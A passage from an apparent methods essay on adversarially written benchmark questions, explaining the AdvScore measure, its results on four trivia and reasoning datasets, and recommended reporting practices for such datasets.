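*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ(β − θ)]).

The probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty. It rises steeply with skill when γ is high, but stays close to 50% for everyone when γ is near zero.

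Sung and colleagues compare two questions to show why the share of correct answers isn't enough to judge a question. "What is a capital of Georgia?" is unclear because Georgia could be the American state or the country. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is clear but difficult. The same share of people might answer each one correctly, but more knowledgeable people would have a much bigger advantage on the second.

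The next table applies the formula to three invented questions, for a skilled person with β = 1 and a skilled model with β = −1.

| Question | θ | γ | Person correct (%) | Model correct (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mainly for the model | 0 | 1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 46.2 |
| Hard for both | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 |

Only the first question has a large margin. A question with a wrong answer key would usually look like the second, since neither people nor models would give the official answer.

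AdvScore starts from this margin, μ, as a proportion. It compares the average skill of the above-average people with that of the above-average models. The full formula for a question is

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ).

Here κ ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions that give more information about a test-taker's skill. The term δ measures how much the predicted success of the most skilled people varies. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

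Sung and colleagues divide by 1 + δ to penalise unclear questions, but this may not have that effect. An unclear question has a low γ, so the formula predicts nearly the same chance of success for every expert, and δ is close to zero. δ is larger for clear questions that separate good experts from very good ones. In their results, the two datasets with the highest κ also have the highest δ. Unclear questions still score low, mainly because their margins are small.

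They applied the measure to four text-only datasets, with answers from people and ten language models. One was AdvQA, their new set of 182 trivia questions, which is unrelated to AdVQA. Another was the trivia set by Wallace and colleagues. The other two were FM2, which contains factual claims to judge as true or false, and Bamboogle, which contains questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the second largest American state.

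| Dataset | Margin μ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia set | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Trivia by Wallace and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

By 2024, two of the four supposedly adversarial sets were easier for skilled models than for skilled people. When the researchers repeated the calculation with each year's models from 2020 on, the older trivia set started with the highest score and then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had scored below zero since 2022. A fixed set of fooling questions can therefore stop being adversarial within a few years.

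The scores also depend on who answers. Eight teams of trivia experts helped to answer the new set, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. Sung and colleagues quote the human response to "Who directed the highest grossing film?" as "No idea", which suggests a gap in knowledge more than a fault in the question. An expert editor and the players also removed more than half of the new set's original 399 questions. The new set's lead may owe as much to the choice of answerers and the editing as to the way people wrote the questions.

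This problem should affect questions about photographs less, since most people are good at looking at pictures. People score 89% on AdVQA, so its questions are not hard for everyone. AdvScore could identify the individual questions that even careful people tend to miss. To calculate it, researchers would need to know which worker gave each answer, and enough workers would have to answer the same questions.

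### What researchers should report

Researchers who collect fooling questions should publish the reported error rate, the validated error rate, and the rule for confirming a failure. The difference between the rates helps readers judge how many false reports the checkers had to catch. People who neither wrote nor checked the questions should also answer them without seeing the model's answer. Scoring the model separately on the questions where these people all agree would show whether its errors depend on disputed answers.

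The ranking should exclude the attacked model's score. Phang and colleagues advise against using that model to judge how hard a dataset is, and recommend testing a wide range of others. Testing several copies of the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, would show how much of the difficulty is specific to the attacked copy. If researchers use scores on fooling questions to choose model checkpoints, they should do so for every model or say which ones they had to treat differently.

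Researchers should report a model's score on ordinary questions alongside its score on fooling questions. Sheng and colleagues ask researchers to keep reporting VQA v2 results, so that progress on AdVQA doesn't come at the expense of common questions. For projects with several rounds, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every round and on any good fixed test set, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight.

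Failed attempts are worth publishing too, because the successes alone can't show why counting questions made up a growing share of AVQA. A record of every attempt, with its question type and an anonymous code for the writer, would let others calculate how often each type succeeded and check whether a few writers produced most of the failures.

A published test needs maintenance. Zhai and colleagues kept their uncertain items in a separate set and recorded what kind of expert could settle each one. A test made of image questions written to fool models could include a similar list of disputed answers. Each correction should come with a new version number and new scores for the older models. Otherwise, a later model may appear to be better only because the answer key was corrected.
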